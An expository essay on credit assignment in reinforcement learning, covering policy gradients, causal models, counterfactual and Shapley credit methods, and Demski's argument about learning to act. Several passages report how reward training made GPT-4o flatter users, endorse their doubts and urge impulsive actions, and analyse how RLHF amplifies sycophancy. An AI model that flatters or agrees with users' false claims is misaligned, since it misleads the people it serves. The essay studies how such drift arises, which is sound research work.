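# What causes a learner to change its behaviour: causal models and credit assignment

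## How a learning system turns feedback into changed parameters

Credit assignment is the part of learning that turns feedback about a system's performance into changes to the parts that produced that performance. In a neural network, the changeable parts are the parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the network maps an input to an output. Reinforcement learning trains such a network by letting it act, scoring its behaviour with a number called the reward, and adjusting the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This works even if nobody knows why a particular score was high, so training can change a system in ways its designers did not intend.

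In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

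"What caused the flattery?" can mean at least three things here. The first is which actions caused the reward, or which words in an answer affected the user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Counterfactual credit methods are meant to answer this by comparing an action with its alternatives. The second is what caused the parameter update. Explaining why the parameters moved by a certain amount at a certain step requires the network's state and the arithmetic of the update as well as the ratings. The third is what in training caused the later behaviour, or which ratings, prompts or reward signals would have had to be different for the flattery never to appear. When the possible causes are individual training examples, this work is called data attribution. OpenAI's tentative explanation covers only the third question. OpenAI lists factors that "may have played a part" but reports no training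 run with one of them left out.

### From a scored reply to an update

In a toy example, a chat model replies to a user who has just said something false. The reply consists of an opening, a verdict on the user's claim, and a sign-off, in that order. The opening is warm or cool with equal probability. The verdict agrees with the user 80% of the time after a warm opening and 20% of the time after a cool one. An automatic grader gives the reply a reward of 1 if the opening is warm and 0 if it is cool, regardless of the verdict.

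The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, here the probabilities for the next part of the reply. One recorded run of the policy, with its situations, actions and rewards, is a rollout. The return is the total reward that follows a given moment, usually with a discount on later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The toy model has a single reward at the end and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so a warm reply has a return of 1 at every point along the way. The baseline is a reference level that the learner subtracts from the return; the average reward for this prompt, 0.5, will serve. What remains is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than the baseline an action did: +0.5 for a warm reply and −0.5 for a cool one.

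An update rule is the procedure that computes a parameter update from data, feedback and the learner's current state. Policy-gradient methods, the standard family for training language models by reinforcement, use this one:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\Delta\theta$ for the change in them. The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at time $t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, $a_t$, in situation $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of the logarithm of this probability is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) splits the formula into a direction and a score. A positive score makes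 the action more likely next time, and a negative score makes it less likely.

The baseline may depend on the situation but not on the action. It then leaves the average update unchanged, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) show in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The probabilities of all the actions sum to 1 whatever the parameters, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by the baseline still gives zero. A good baseline only makes the updates less noisy.

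A learner can also estimate advantages from predictions along the way, without relying on the whole return. A value function $V(s)$ estimates the return to expect from situation $s$ under the current policy. The one-step temporal-difference error compares two successive estimates:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the return predicted before the action, $r_t$ is the immediate reward, and $V(s_{t+1})$ is the return predicted from the next state, which $\gamma$ discounts. The error is positive when a step turns out better than predicted.

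Two algorithms common in the literature build on the policy-gradient formula. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which computes advantages from temporal-difference errors and clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. The clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old policy in one round. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a learned value function. It samples several replies to the same prompt and estimates the baseline from their scores, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes.

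The choice matters a good deal for who gets the credit. Suppose the toy model writes a warm opening, agrees with the false claim, signs off and receives a reward of 1. The table gives the advantage of each part under three ways of computing it. (GRPO usually also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which the table leaves out.)

| Part of the reply | One advantage for the whole reply | Temporal-difference error, exact value function | Temporal-difference error, value function that depends only on the verdict |
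|---|---|---|---|
| Warm opening | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Agreement | +0.5 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Sign-off | +0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |

Mishra and colleagues prove that when the only reward comes at the end, GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole reply, so every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same credit, including filler. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls this *episode-level credit* and contrasts it with the token-level credit that PPO gets from its value function.

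An exact value function gives all the credit to the warm opening, because the expected return rises from 0.5 to 1 there and doesn't change afterwards. The last column shows the credit from a poor value function, whose predictions depend only on the verdict. Because 80% of agreeing replies score 1, its prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the model agrees. Agreement then gets credit and disagreement gets blame, although neither affects the score, so finer credit is better only if the value function's predictions are good.

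The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky posed the general problem in 1961. Success in chess is clearly defined, but every win or loss follows from a vast number of internal decisions, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a success among them. He considered giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit, but thought this could work only if the decisions were sufficiently independent. As a warning, he cited a program by Friedberg that generated 64-instruction programs at random and reinforced the individual instructions after each success. It took about a thousand times longer than pure chance to solve very simple problems. Minsky thought this was because the credit belonged to groups of instructions working together.

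*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) collects half a dozen later paraphrases of Minsky's question. Nearly all of them are about past actions and future outcomes, which is narrower than "internal decisions", a phrase that can also cover the parts of the machine that made the choice. The survey does not cover the assignment of credit to individual parameters, which it calls structural credit assignment.

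### The same reply as a causal model

The phrase "did nothing to earn" needs a definition, and causal models supply one. A structural causal model consists of variables, independent noise terms, and equations that say how each variable arises from its causes. For the toy reply, let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1:

- Tone is warm if $N_1 < 0.5$, and otherwise cool.
- Agreement is "yes" if $N_2 < 0.8$ when Tone is warm, or if $N_2 < 0.2$ when Tone is cool.
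- Reward is 1 if Tone is warm, and otherwise 0.

Each equation is a mechanism, the function that produces one variable from its causes. The model's graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect: Agreement ← Tone → Reward.

In the records of this system, 80% of agreeing replies and 20% of disagreeing replies earn the reward. An intervention sets a variable by hand, or replaces the equation that produces it, and leaves the other equations alone. Judea Pearl's notation for this is *do*. Under do(Agreement = yes), the model agrees every time, the opening is still warm half the time, and the average reward is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 under do(Agreement = no), so agreement has no effect on reward, even though the two are correlated in the records.

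A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular rollout if something had been different but the noise had been the same. Suppose a reply opened warmly and agreed, and we want the probability that it would still have agreed with a cool opening. Because it agreed, $N_2$ must have been below 0.8. A cool reply agrees only if $N_2$ is below 0.2, so the probability is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. An intervention that makes every opening cool gives 20% agreement. The two figures differ because the counterfactual takes into account that $N_2$ was below 0.8 in this rollout. The counterfactual probability also depends on the exact form of the equations. A different equation for Agreement could produce the same 80% and 20% rates but a different counterfactual probability.

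The last tool is d-separation, a rule for telling from a graph which variables must be independent among cases that share the same values of some other variables. If the cases share a value of X, every path that runs through X as a chain (→ X →) or a fork (← X →) is blocked. A collider (→ X ←) blocks a path unless the cases are selected by the value of the collider or of one of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated and therefore independent among those cases. In the toy model, Tone is a fork on the only path between Agreement and Reward, so agreement carries no information about the reward among warm replies or among cool ones.

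Such comparisons are possible only if someone has recorded the tone. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a medical example in which the common cause, severity, is missing from the data. Doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense a severe condition, and severe conditions end badly, so the records link aggressive treatment to bad outcomes even if the treatment helps. A learner that collects its own data has an advantage over a statistician working from those records. The toy policy picks its verdict from the prompt, the opening and a fresh random number, so the replies that share a prompt and an opening amount to a small randomised experiment on the verdict.

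### How a behaviour can gain from a reward it did not earn

That experiment protects the average update, but not each individual one. If one parameter sets the log-odds of agreeing after a warm opening, and the model agrees 80% of the time, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.2 when it agrees and −0.8 when it disagrees. With an advantage of +0.5 for the whole reply, an agreeing rollout pushes the parameter up by 0.1 (times the step size) and a disagreeing one pushes it down by 0.4. Agreement is four times as common, so the pushes cancel on average, but a short run of agreeing replies still leaves the model slightly more agreeable for reasons unrelated to the grader. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the general problem: when feedback is delayed and noisy, lucky outcomes are hard to tell from the results of good decisions. The update also depends on the other replies in the group. Under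 GRPO, a reply that scores 0.6 becomes more likely if the group averages 0.5 and less likely if it averages 0.7, so a full account of what caused the update has to include replies that share only a prompt with this one.

More data will not remove every discrepancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised learner that maximises reward while paying a penalty for departing from its starting policy. Its new probability for each reply is proportional to the old probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the training optimises. They prove that the rate of any behaviour rises exactly when the behaviour covaries, under the starting policy, with $e^{\beta r}$. For weak optimisation the change is approximately

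$$\beta \, \mathrm{Cov}(\text{behaviour}, \text{reward})$$

The theorem applies even when the behaviour did not cause the reward. In the toy model, the covariance between agreement and reward is 0.15, and agreement with the false claim rises from 50% to about 64% under the exact formula with $\beta = 1$. The grader rewarded warm openings and never scored agreement. The model still agrees after 80% of warm openings, as it did before, but the reward made warm openings more frequent, and this caused the extra agreement. In their experiments with learned rewards, Shapira and colleagues found such drift in every configuration they considered.

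Because a trained network uses the same parameters for every prompt, a reward applied under one prompt can also change behaviour under others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited, the reward scored replies with creature words above replies to the same problem without them. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company infers that the habit transferred, and points to a loop in which model-written text containing these metaphors became training data for later models. The investigation is good, but the parallel rise is observational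 evidence, and a controlled test would train the same model again without the reward.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment much closer to that standard. The researchers trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and varied the rubric given to the automated judge that supplied the reward. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, they trained one copy under a rubric that emphasised the value and another under a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the "emphasised" copy showed more inappropriate agreement in all 20 pairs. The average difference was 2.95 percentage points, up from 0.34 at step 10. Because the researchers set the rubric themselves, this is evidence about a cause of later behaviour. However, they had selected these values as likely to make a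 judge favour sycophancy, and when they drew 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

The same researchers obtained a larger effect without changing any parameters. Across 14 finished models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also changed how the model used memory of its users, and OpenAI reported that memory made the flattery worse in some cases. A user could not have told how much of the new flattery came from changed parameters and how much from what the system had placed before the question.

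## Crediting actions by their effects instead of their timing

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, credits each action with the whole return that follows it. It leaves out earlier rewards, because the action cannot have affected them, but counts every later reward, whatever caused it. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) calls this *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this".

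The fallacy does no harm on average, because a later reward unrelated to the action comes equally often after every action the policy might pick in that situation. The reward's pushes cancel over many runs, as they did for agreement in the toy reply, but not in a single run. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an extreme case, a one-step task in which a fair coin is worth 100 points and the right action is worth 1. The coin gives the return a standard deviation of 50, so a learner that compares average returns needs about 20,000 runs of each action before the difference of 1 is twice its standard error. If it could repeat a run with the other action and the same coin result, one pair of runs would be enough.

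Many learners reduce the noise by discounting, which favours recent actions. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues rearrange the discounted update in *Would I have gotten that reward?* to show that each reward reinforces an action $k$ steps earlier with weight $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action 100 steps before the reward gets a weight of 0.37, and one 500 steps before gets 0.007. Discounting also makes the credit wrong on average if the aim is to maximise total reward.

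### A game of skill and luck

Li and colleagues compare credit methods on a small game that can be illustrated in two steps. The first action leads to either the Skill branch or the Luck branch. On the Skill branch, one final action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. On the Luck branch, a fair coin flip determines the reward, regardless of the final action. Under the policy, all available actions are equally likely at each step.

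Both branches give an average reward of 0.5, so the value before each action is 0.5. A run that ends with a reward of 1 therefore gives both its actions an estimated advantage of +0.5, on either branch. The exact advantages average over everything that could have happened next. The first action has an exact advantage of 0, because the branches are equally good under this policy. On Skill, the winning final action has +0.5 and the losing one has −0.5. On Luck, the final action has 0. The single-run estimates average out to these values over many runs, and most of the methods below aim to reach them in fewer.

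### Reasoning back from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how relevant the action was to it. Their hindsight distribution $h(a \mid s, s')$ is the probability that the policy chose action $a$ in state $s$, given that the run later reached state $s'$. By Bayes' rule, dividing it by the policy's ordinary probability gives

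$$\frac{h(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)}{P(s' \mid s)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching $s'$, and a ratio above 1 means that it helped. The advantage becomes

$$A(s,a) = r(s,a) - r^{\pi}(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k \left(\frac{h(a \mid s, s_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right) r_k\right]$$

where $r^{\pi}(s)$ is the average immediate reward under the policy and $s_k$ and $r_k$ are the state and reward $k$ steps later. A reward with a ratio of 1 drops out, however large it is. The formula also works for actions that the policy did not take, so a single run can update all of them. It needs no model of the noise, because it compares only how often things happen across runs.

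The results depend heavily on what counts as the outcome. If the final state of the game shows which branch the run took, the ratio for the chosen first action is 2, and this action gets credit for a reward that occurs just as often on the other branch. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a slightly simplified version of the method is identical to REINFORCE. States can also contain too little information. Hindsight credit fails in a longer version of the game, which Li and colleagues attribute to the two branches ending in the same observation.

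Harutyunyan and colleagues also propose using the return as the outcome, which multiplies each return $Z$ by $1 - \pi(a \mid s)/h(a \mid s, Z)$. For rewarded runs of the game, this gives the correct advantages, which are 0.5 for the winning final action on Skill and 0 for everything else. But the losing action on Skill should get −0.5, and it gets 0 because its return is 0. The theorem behind the formula assumes that every action could have produced every return, but the losing action can never produce a return of 1. Meulemans and colleagues note that this estimator is biased in many relevant environments.

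Their own method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on a "rewarding outcome" $u$, which is either the reward or a learned code for the object that supplied it. The contribution of an action is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(u \mid s,a)}{P(u \mid s)} - 1$$

where the probabilities are of meeting $u$ at some later point. If the reward arrives one step after the final action, a reward of 1 on Skill gives the winning action a contribution of +1 and the losing action −1, although the run never tried the losing action. On Luck both final actions get 0, and so do both first actions. The resulting updates are unbiased if $u$ contains everything needed to predict the reward. In a simplified setting with one decision and one final reward, Meulemans and colleagues prove that the noise is lowest when $u$ is the reward itself and can only grow as $u$ carries more information about earlier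 actions. In their experiments, an agent had to pick up a key long before it reached a door. COCOA kept working as the distance grew, while hindsight credit and the other baselines got worse.

Despite its name, this method compares averages over many runs, so its "counterfactual" is what causal models call an intervention.

The hindsight distribution is hard to learn because it changes whenever the policy does. Schubert (2022) tested state-based hindsight credit in a master's thesis, *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, and found that the estimate lagged behind the policy. With a perfect hindsight distribution, the method significantly outperformed ordinary credit on all the tasks. Extra training on runs from a different policy could make the estimate worse, while building the current policy into the estimator helped it keep up.

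### Taking the luck out of the baseline

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate a different approach with the example of Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. REINFORCE would make all of Alice's mistakes more likely. An ordinary baseline does not help much, because before the game Alice had no reason to expect more than a 50% chance of winning. After the game she knows how good Megan is, and Megan's ability did not depend on how Alice played. If the baseline takes Megan's ability into account, it is close to 1, so the win barely changes Alice's behaviour.

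In general, let $\Phi_t$ be some information from the rest of the run. Counterfactual credit assignment (CCA) replaces the usual baseline $V(s_t)$ with one that also depends on $\Phi_t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)$$

Including $\Phi_t$ in the baseline keeps the update unbiased if $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action $a_t$ given $s_t$, and the advantage estimate is then never noisier than the ordinary one. In the game of skill and luck, suppose the coin is flipped on every run and shown afterwards. After a rewarded Luck run, the baseline for the final action is 1, so that action gets no credit. If the coin is visible only on the Luck branch, it reveals which branch the agent chose, so it cannot go into the baseline for the first action.

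CCA learns $\Phi_t$ with a neural network that takes the whole run as input. One part of the training makes $\Phi_t$ useful for predicting the return, and another penalises it if a second network can use it to predict the action. Without the penalty, information about the action leaks into the baseline, which then cancels the action's effect. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, in which the agent attributes every outcome to chance and stops learning. In a one-step test with almost no noise, a little information about the action still leaked through $\Phi_t$, which lowered CCA's performance.

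CCA's benefit was clearest in a task where an agent must pick up a key, collect ten apples and then open a door for a reward of 1. In one version, every apple in an episode was worth either 1 or 10 points, chosen at random for each episode, so the total from the apples varied by far more than the door was worth. A standard actor-critic learner, which uses a learned value function as its baseline, needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while CCA learned to open it quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1, both learners solved the task perfectly.

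CCA needs no explicit model of the noise, but reading its results as counterfactuals requires further assumptions, because different causal models can fit the same data and imply different counterfactuals. The equation for Agreement in the toy reply was an example. Mesnard and colleagues show that the data are enough to determine the counterfactuals if the comparison uses only $\Phi_t$, the independence condition holds, and the causal model is "faithful", meaning that independences between variables come from the structure of its graph and not from effects that happen to cancel.

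The independence condition also applies to groups of language models. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a "Thinker" model that helps a solver model. The Thinker's credit is the joint reward minus the reward the solver gets when working alone. The solo reward can serve as a baseline only if the training system samples the solver's solo attempt independently of what the Thinker has just written.

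### Replaying a run with other actions

Li and colleagues test counterfactuals directly by replaying a recorded run in a simulator with some of its actions changed. They set four requirements for causal credit. An action with no effect on the outcome gets zero credit (admissibility), and an action with an effect gets nonzero credit (power). If two actions have equal effects, the one whose outcome-changing alternatives were more probable gets more credit (normality). If the alternatives are equally probable, the action with the larger effect gets more (effect scaling).

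The replacement actions come from a *baseline policy*, which is different from the baseline subtracted from a return. To replay a run, the simulator starts in the recorded first state. At each step selected for replacement, it draws an action from the baseline policy. At the other steps, it reuses the recorded action if the replay is in the recorded state, and otherwise draws one from the current policy. If both the state and the action match the record, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise, it draws new ones.

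The loss from replacing a set of actions is the recorded return minus the average replayed return. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, splits the total loss between the actions. Each action's share is the amount that replacing it adds to the loss, averaged over every order in which the actions could be replaced. Researchers also use the Shapley value to divide credit among training examples.

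Take a rewarded Skill run, with the policy as its own baseline policy. If only the first action is replaced, half the replays stay on Skill and win again, and the other half go to Luck and average 0.5. The overall average is 0.75, a loss of 0.25. Replacing only the final action gives an average of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. Replacing both also gives a loss of 0.5. The credits are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.25) + \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.5) = 0.125$$

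$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5 - 0.25) = 0.375$$

They add up to 0.5, the amount by which the run beat the average.

For a rewarded Luck run, the answer depends on the coin. The simulation rule draws a new reward whenever the final action changes, as if each final action had its own coin. One could equally suppose that the branch has a single coin, which lands the same way whatever the agent does. The two versions produce identical data but different credits:

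| Credit in a rewarded run | Skill, first action | Skill, final action | Luck, first action | Luck, final action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return minus value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact advantage | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley, a coin for each final action | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Shapley, one coin for the branch | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |

Neither version matches the comparison in Li and colleagues' opening figure. They state that their method gives the first action more credit on Skill than on Luck, and gives the final action on Luck no credit. In rewarded runs, both versions give the first action more credit on Luck than on Skill, and their own simulation rule gives the final action on Luck 0.1875. Unrewarded Luck runs give the same credits with a minus sign, so both Luck credits average zero over the coin's outcomes. Using these averages would restore the published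 ordering, but only by comparing a winning Skill run with an average Luck run, since the first action on Skill also averages zero when losing runs are included.

The appendix meant to explain the comparison contains no worked numbers. It does include a scorecard, based on another task, in which COCOA and an exact version of quantile credit assignment both pass the test of giving zero credit to non-causes. According to the caption of the opening figure, only the advantage and the new method do this on Luck. The full benchmark avoids one of the problems, because its Luck reward arrives near the start of the run and replacing the final action cannot change it.

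Li and colleagues assume that noise is independent across combinations of state and action. They correctly say that this restricts only the causal model, not the task, but the choice of model still affects how credit is divided among actions.

The proof of the "power" requirement also has a gap. It shows that at least one term in the Shapley sum is not zero, but the terms can cancel. Suppose the first action leads either to a guaranteed reward of 1 or to a branch where the final action, picked at random, gives a reward of 0 or 2. In a run that took the guaranteed reward, the first action gets zero credit, although the other branch would always have given a different reward.

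### Whether the best policy stays the same

A learner that trains on these credits instead of the original rewards should still end up with the same best policy. Li and colleagues argue that the credits in a run add up to $Y - Y'$, where $Y$ is the recorded return and $Y'$ is the return with every action replaced. If the baseline policy is fixed, the average of $Y'$ does not depend on the policy being trained, so the policy with the highest total credit also has the highest return.

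Training, however, uses the current policy as its own baseline policy. $Y$ and $Y'$ then have the same average, so the total credit averages zero whether the policy is good or bad. The argument therefore works only if the learner treats the baseline policy as fixed while computing each update.

According to the supporting lemma, which is a stronger claim, multiplying each action's gradient by its own credit gives the same average update as multiplying it by the whole return. The lemma as printed is wrong, and the game is a counterexample. If one parameter sets the log-odds of the winning action on Skill, its gradient is 0.5 for the winning action and −0.5 for the losing one. The average update, divided by the step size, is 0.125 with the return and 0.094 with the final action's own credit, which is 0.375 after a win and −0.375 after a loss. The missing 0.031 is in the first action's credit,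 which also depends on what the final action was. The proof works for a different quantity, the sum of all the credits multiplied by the sum of all the gradients. In this game, the update using each action's own credit still points in the right direction.

### What the experiments show

Li and colleagues combined the credits with PPO and a replay buffer that favours parts of runs containing high-credit actions. On a 100-step version of the skill and luck game with no added noise, several older methods did as well as theirs or better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward, their method beat all the others, and ordinary PPO and REINFORCE failed. In another 100-step task, where only the first action mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 10, their method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

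The Combinatorial Lock task tests how well methods handle delayed rewards. The agent has to choose correctly at every step of a chain to earn a reward of 1 at the end, and at each step it can leave for a smaller immediate reward. Leaving is always worse, with about half the discounted value of finishing. All methods began with one successful run in memory. The new method was the only one that still worked beyond 10 steps, and it needed both the Shapley credits and the special replay buffer. It also got worse on long chains, because random replacements nearly always break a successful sequence, so most replays earn nothing.

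These gains require a simulator that can return to earlier states, and the replays use extra steps. On the skill and luck game, one replay doubled the simulation needed for each episode, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes. On the lock it used 16 replays per episode, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it did not need less simulation overall. CCA and COCOA avoid replays but must learn extra models from data. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) proposes an exact but less general test that only counts how often events occur.

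### Whether credit has to be causal

Li and colleagues argue that credit must reflect an action's causal effect. For training, this is too strong. They accept that ordinary advantages already give unbiased gradients, and an exact advantage is itself a causal quantity: it is the average effect of choosing this action in this state, with later actions left to the policy. Mesnard and colleagues make the same distinction when they call action values interventional and not counterfactual. A learner with unlimited data and no discounting could do without any of these methods. (Whether it would have to learn a causal model along the way is a separate question.)

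The experiments fit this view. Counterfactual credit helped most when rewards were noisy or delayed, and it had no advantage on the easy versions of the same tasks. Efficiency alone can matter a great deal, since a difference of billions of steps can decide whether an agent learns at all. But when a learner discounts heavily or relies on a poor value function, its credit is also wrong on average, and more data will not fix that.

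Explaining a single run is harder because there is no single correct answer to estimate. Li and colleagues show this with a 13-step task in which an agent collects a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. If credit is measured against a baseline policy that acts at random, every step gets nearly equal credit. If the baseline instead heads for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. The credit goes to collecting the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would have got wrong.

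The same problem appears when the actions are turns in a conversation. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes C3, a method that replaces one turn with a default and usually relies on a language model to guess how the rest of the conversation would have gone. The quantity being estimated depends on both the default and the model. The survey also discusses a method that assigns credit once the result is known, and warns that knowing the outcome "does not by itself distinguish luck from causal contribution".

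## Whether learning to act requires a causal model

The policy-gradient formula contains no description of the world, yet the policy improves with enough data. But Abram Demski, an AI alignment theorist, argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) that learning to act depends on a model, which either the learner builds or its designers supply. Demski presents the core of the argument as conjecture and uses "model" broadly, for anything from a full simulation of the environment to the assumption that a reward belongs to the game in which it arrived. The argument explains why prediction helps so much, but it does not show that learners need a structural causal model, which is a much stronger requirement.

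### The gradient gap

Demski starts from the idea that, to learn, a system needs a direction in which a small change is more likely than not to be an improvement.

When a learner makes a prediction, the outcome shows which way the prediction should have differed. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, a higher figure would have been better, and the forecaster can calculate the score that 60% or 90% would have earned.

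Acting does not give a learner a causal model, because the learner cannot see which of its actions mattered or what other actions would have brought. The critical action may come at time 12 and the reward at time 32. Even if the learner knows that a particular action brought a reward of 5, it cannot tell whether that is good, because another action might have brought 10.

Demski concludes that learning to act requires updates derived from something that predicts. Feedback on a prediction shows how to change the prediction, but feedback on an action does not show how to change the policy that chose it, so a second learning process has to supply the missing information. Demski calls this difference the *gradient gap*. In an actor-critic learner, the predictor is an explicit component called the critic, which is a learned value function. The actor, which is the policy, becomes more likely to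 repeat actions after which the critic's prediction rose.

A small example shows to what extent this is true. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 5, action B always gives a reward of 10, and the policy picks A 90% of the time. One parameter sets the log-odds of picking A. The table shows the update to that parameter, divided by the step size.

| Score used in the update | Push after A | Push after B | Average push |
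|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | +0.5 | −9 | −0.45 |
| Reward minus predicted reward (5.5) | −0.05 | −4.05 | −0.45 |

With or without the predicted reward subtracted, the updates make B more likely on average. Without the subtraction, nine updates in ten make the worse action more likely, and the learner improves only because the tenth is 18 times as large. Demski's opening premise is too strong, because updates only need to be in the right direction on average. But subtracting a predicted reward makes every update go in the right direction.

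Demski is dissatisfied with the two-part design. The predictor has to be protected from the policy, which could otherwise earn credit by distorting the predictions used to evaluate it. But a useful predictor should also focus on what matters for action, and the protection makes that harder.

### The bucket brigade and its parasites

Learning classifier systems, which John Holland began working on in the 1970s, are a historical example of the danger of corrupted credit. They are collections of small rules that activate one another and trade in a virtual currency. Under an early scheme called the bucket-brigade algorithm, a rule that produces a good output receives money and passes some of it back to the rules that activated it, which do the same. Rules with more money have more influence, so a chain of useful rules can gain money and influence without any central record of which rules helped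 which.

The scheme was vulnerable to parasites, rules that accumulated credit by activating useful rules without contributing anything. Suppose a useful rule receives 10 units of credit and passes half back, in equal shares, to two rules that activated it. One of them detected the right moment to act. The other fires all the time, and the useful rule would have done just as well without it. Each still receives 2.5 units, because the scheme assigns credit according to which rules activated which. Withholding the parasite's share would require working out what would have happened without it, which would be difficult for such a small rule.

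The field split over how to assign credit. Holland's original approach, which credits individual rules, became known as the "Michigan" style. Kenneth De Jong and Stephen Smith founded the "Pittsburgh" approach, which evolves whole sets of rules and judges each by its overall performance.

Demski regards backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, as the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. It also passes credit back along chains, but it calculates how a small change in each part would change the final score. A part that makes no difference to the output gets a gradient of zero. The training program can calculate this because it has access to every operation in the network, but it has no such access to what happens in the world between an action and its reward. Another method, Q-learning, deals with this lack of access by learning to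 predict the long-run reward of each action, but it assumes that the learner can observe the full state of its environment.

### Learning without a predictor

Policy gradients are the obvious objection to the claim that learning to act requires a causal model. REINFORCE predicts neither observations nor rewards and relies on its mistakes cancelling out over many runs. Demski accepts that this eases both difficulties with action, but with much noisier updates and an assumption that similar situations recur. Designers usually guarantee this by dividing experience into episodes, such as separate games of chess, and assuming that no reward depends on an earlier episode. An animal cannot divide its life this way. The alternative is an *ergodic* environment, one that keeps returning to the same states and where the effects of the learner's earlier actions eventually disappear.

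Demski discusses two theoretical systems that relax these assumptions. Optimal Direct Policy Search, which Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber developed, tries every computable policy for longer and longer periods and needs an ergodic environment. Schmidhuber's earlier system chooses when to evaluate its recent changes, and undoes them if its recent average reward has fallen below its lifetime average. It works without episodes, but fails if the reward drifts steadily downwards for reasons unrelated to the policy. Every recent period then has a lower average reward than the past, so the system keeps undoing what it has learned. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable models of its environment, would predict the decline, but it has to assume that the true environment is computable.

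This reply shows that policy gradients rest on an assumption, but not that they rest on a model. Prediction also depends on similar situations recurring. A forecaster who never met two similar situations would learn which way to correct each forecast and still be no better at the next one. In the discussion below the essay, Demski granted that REINFORCE with discounting might be a real counterexample if the discount expresses how much the learner cares about later rewards rather than a belief about what caused them.

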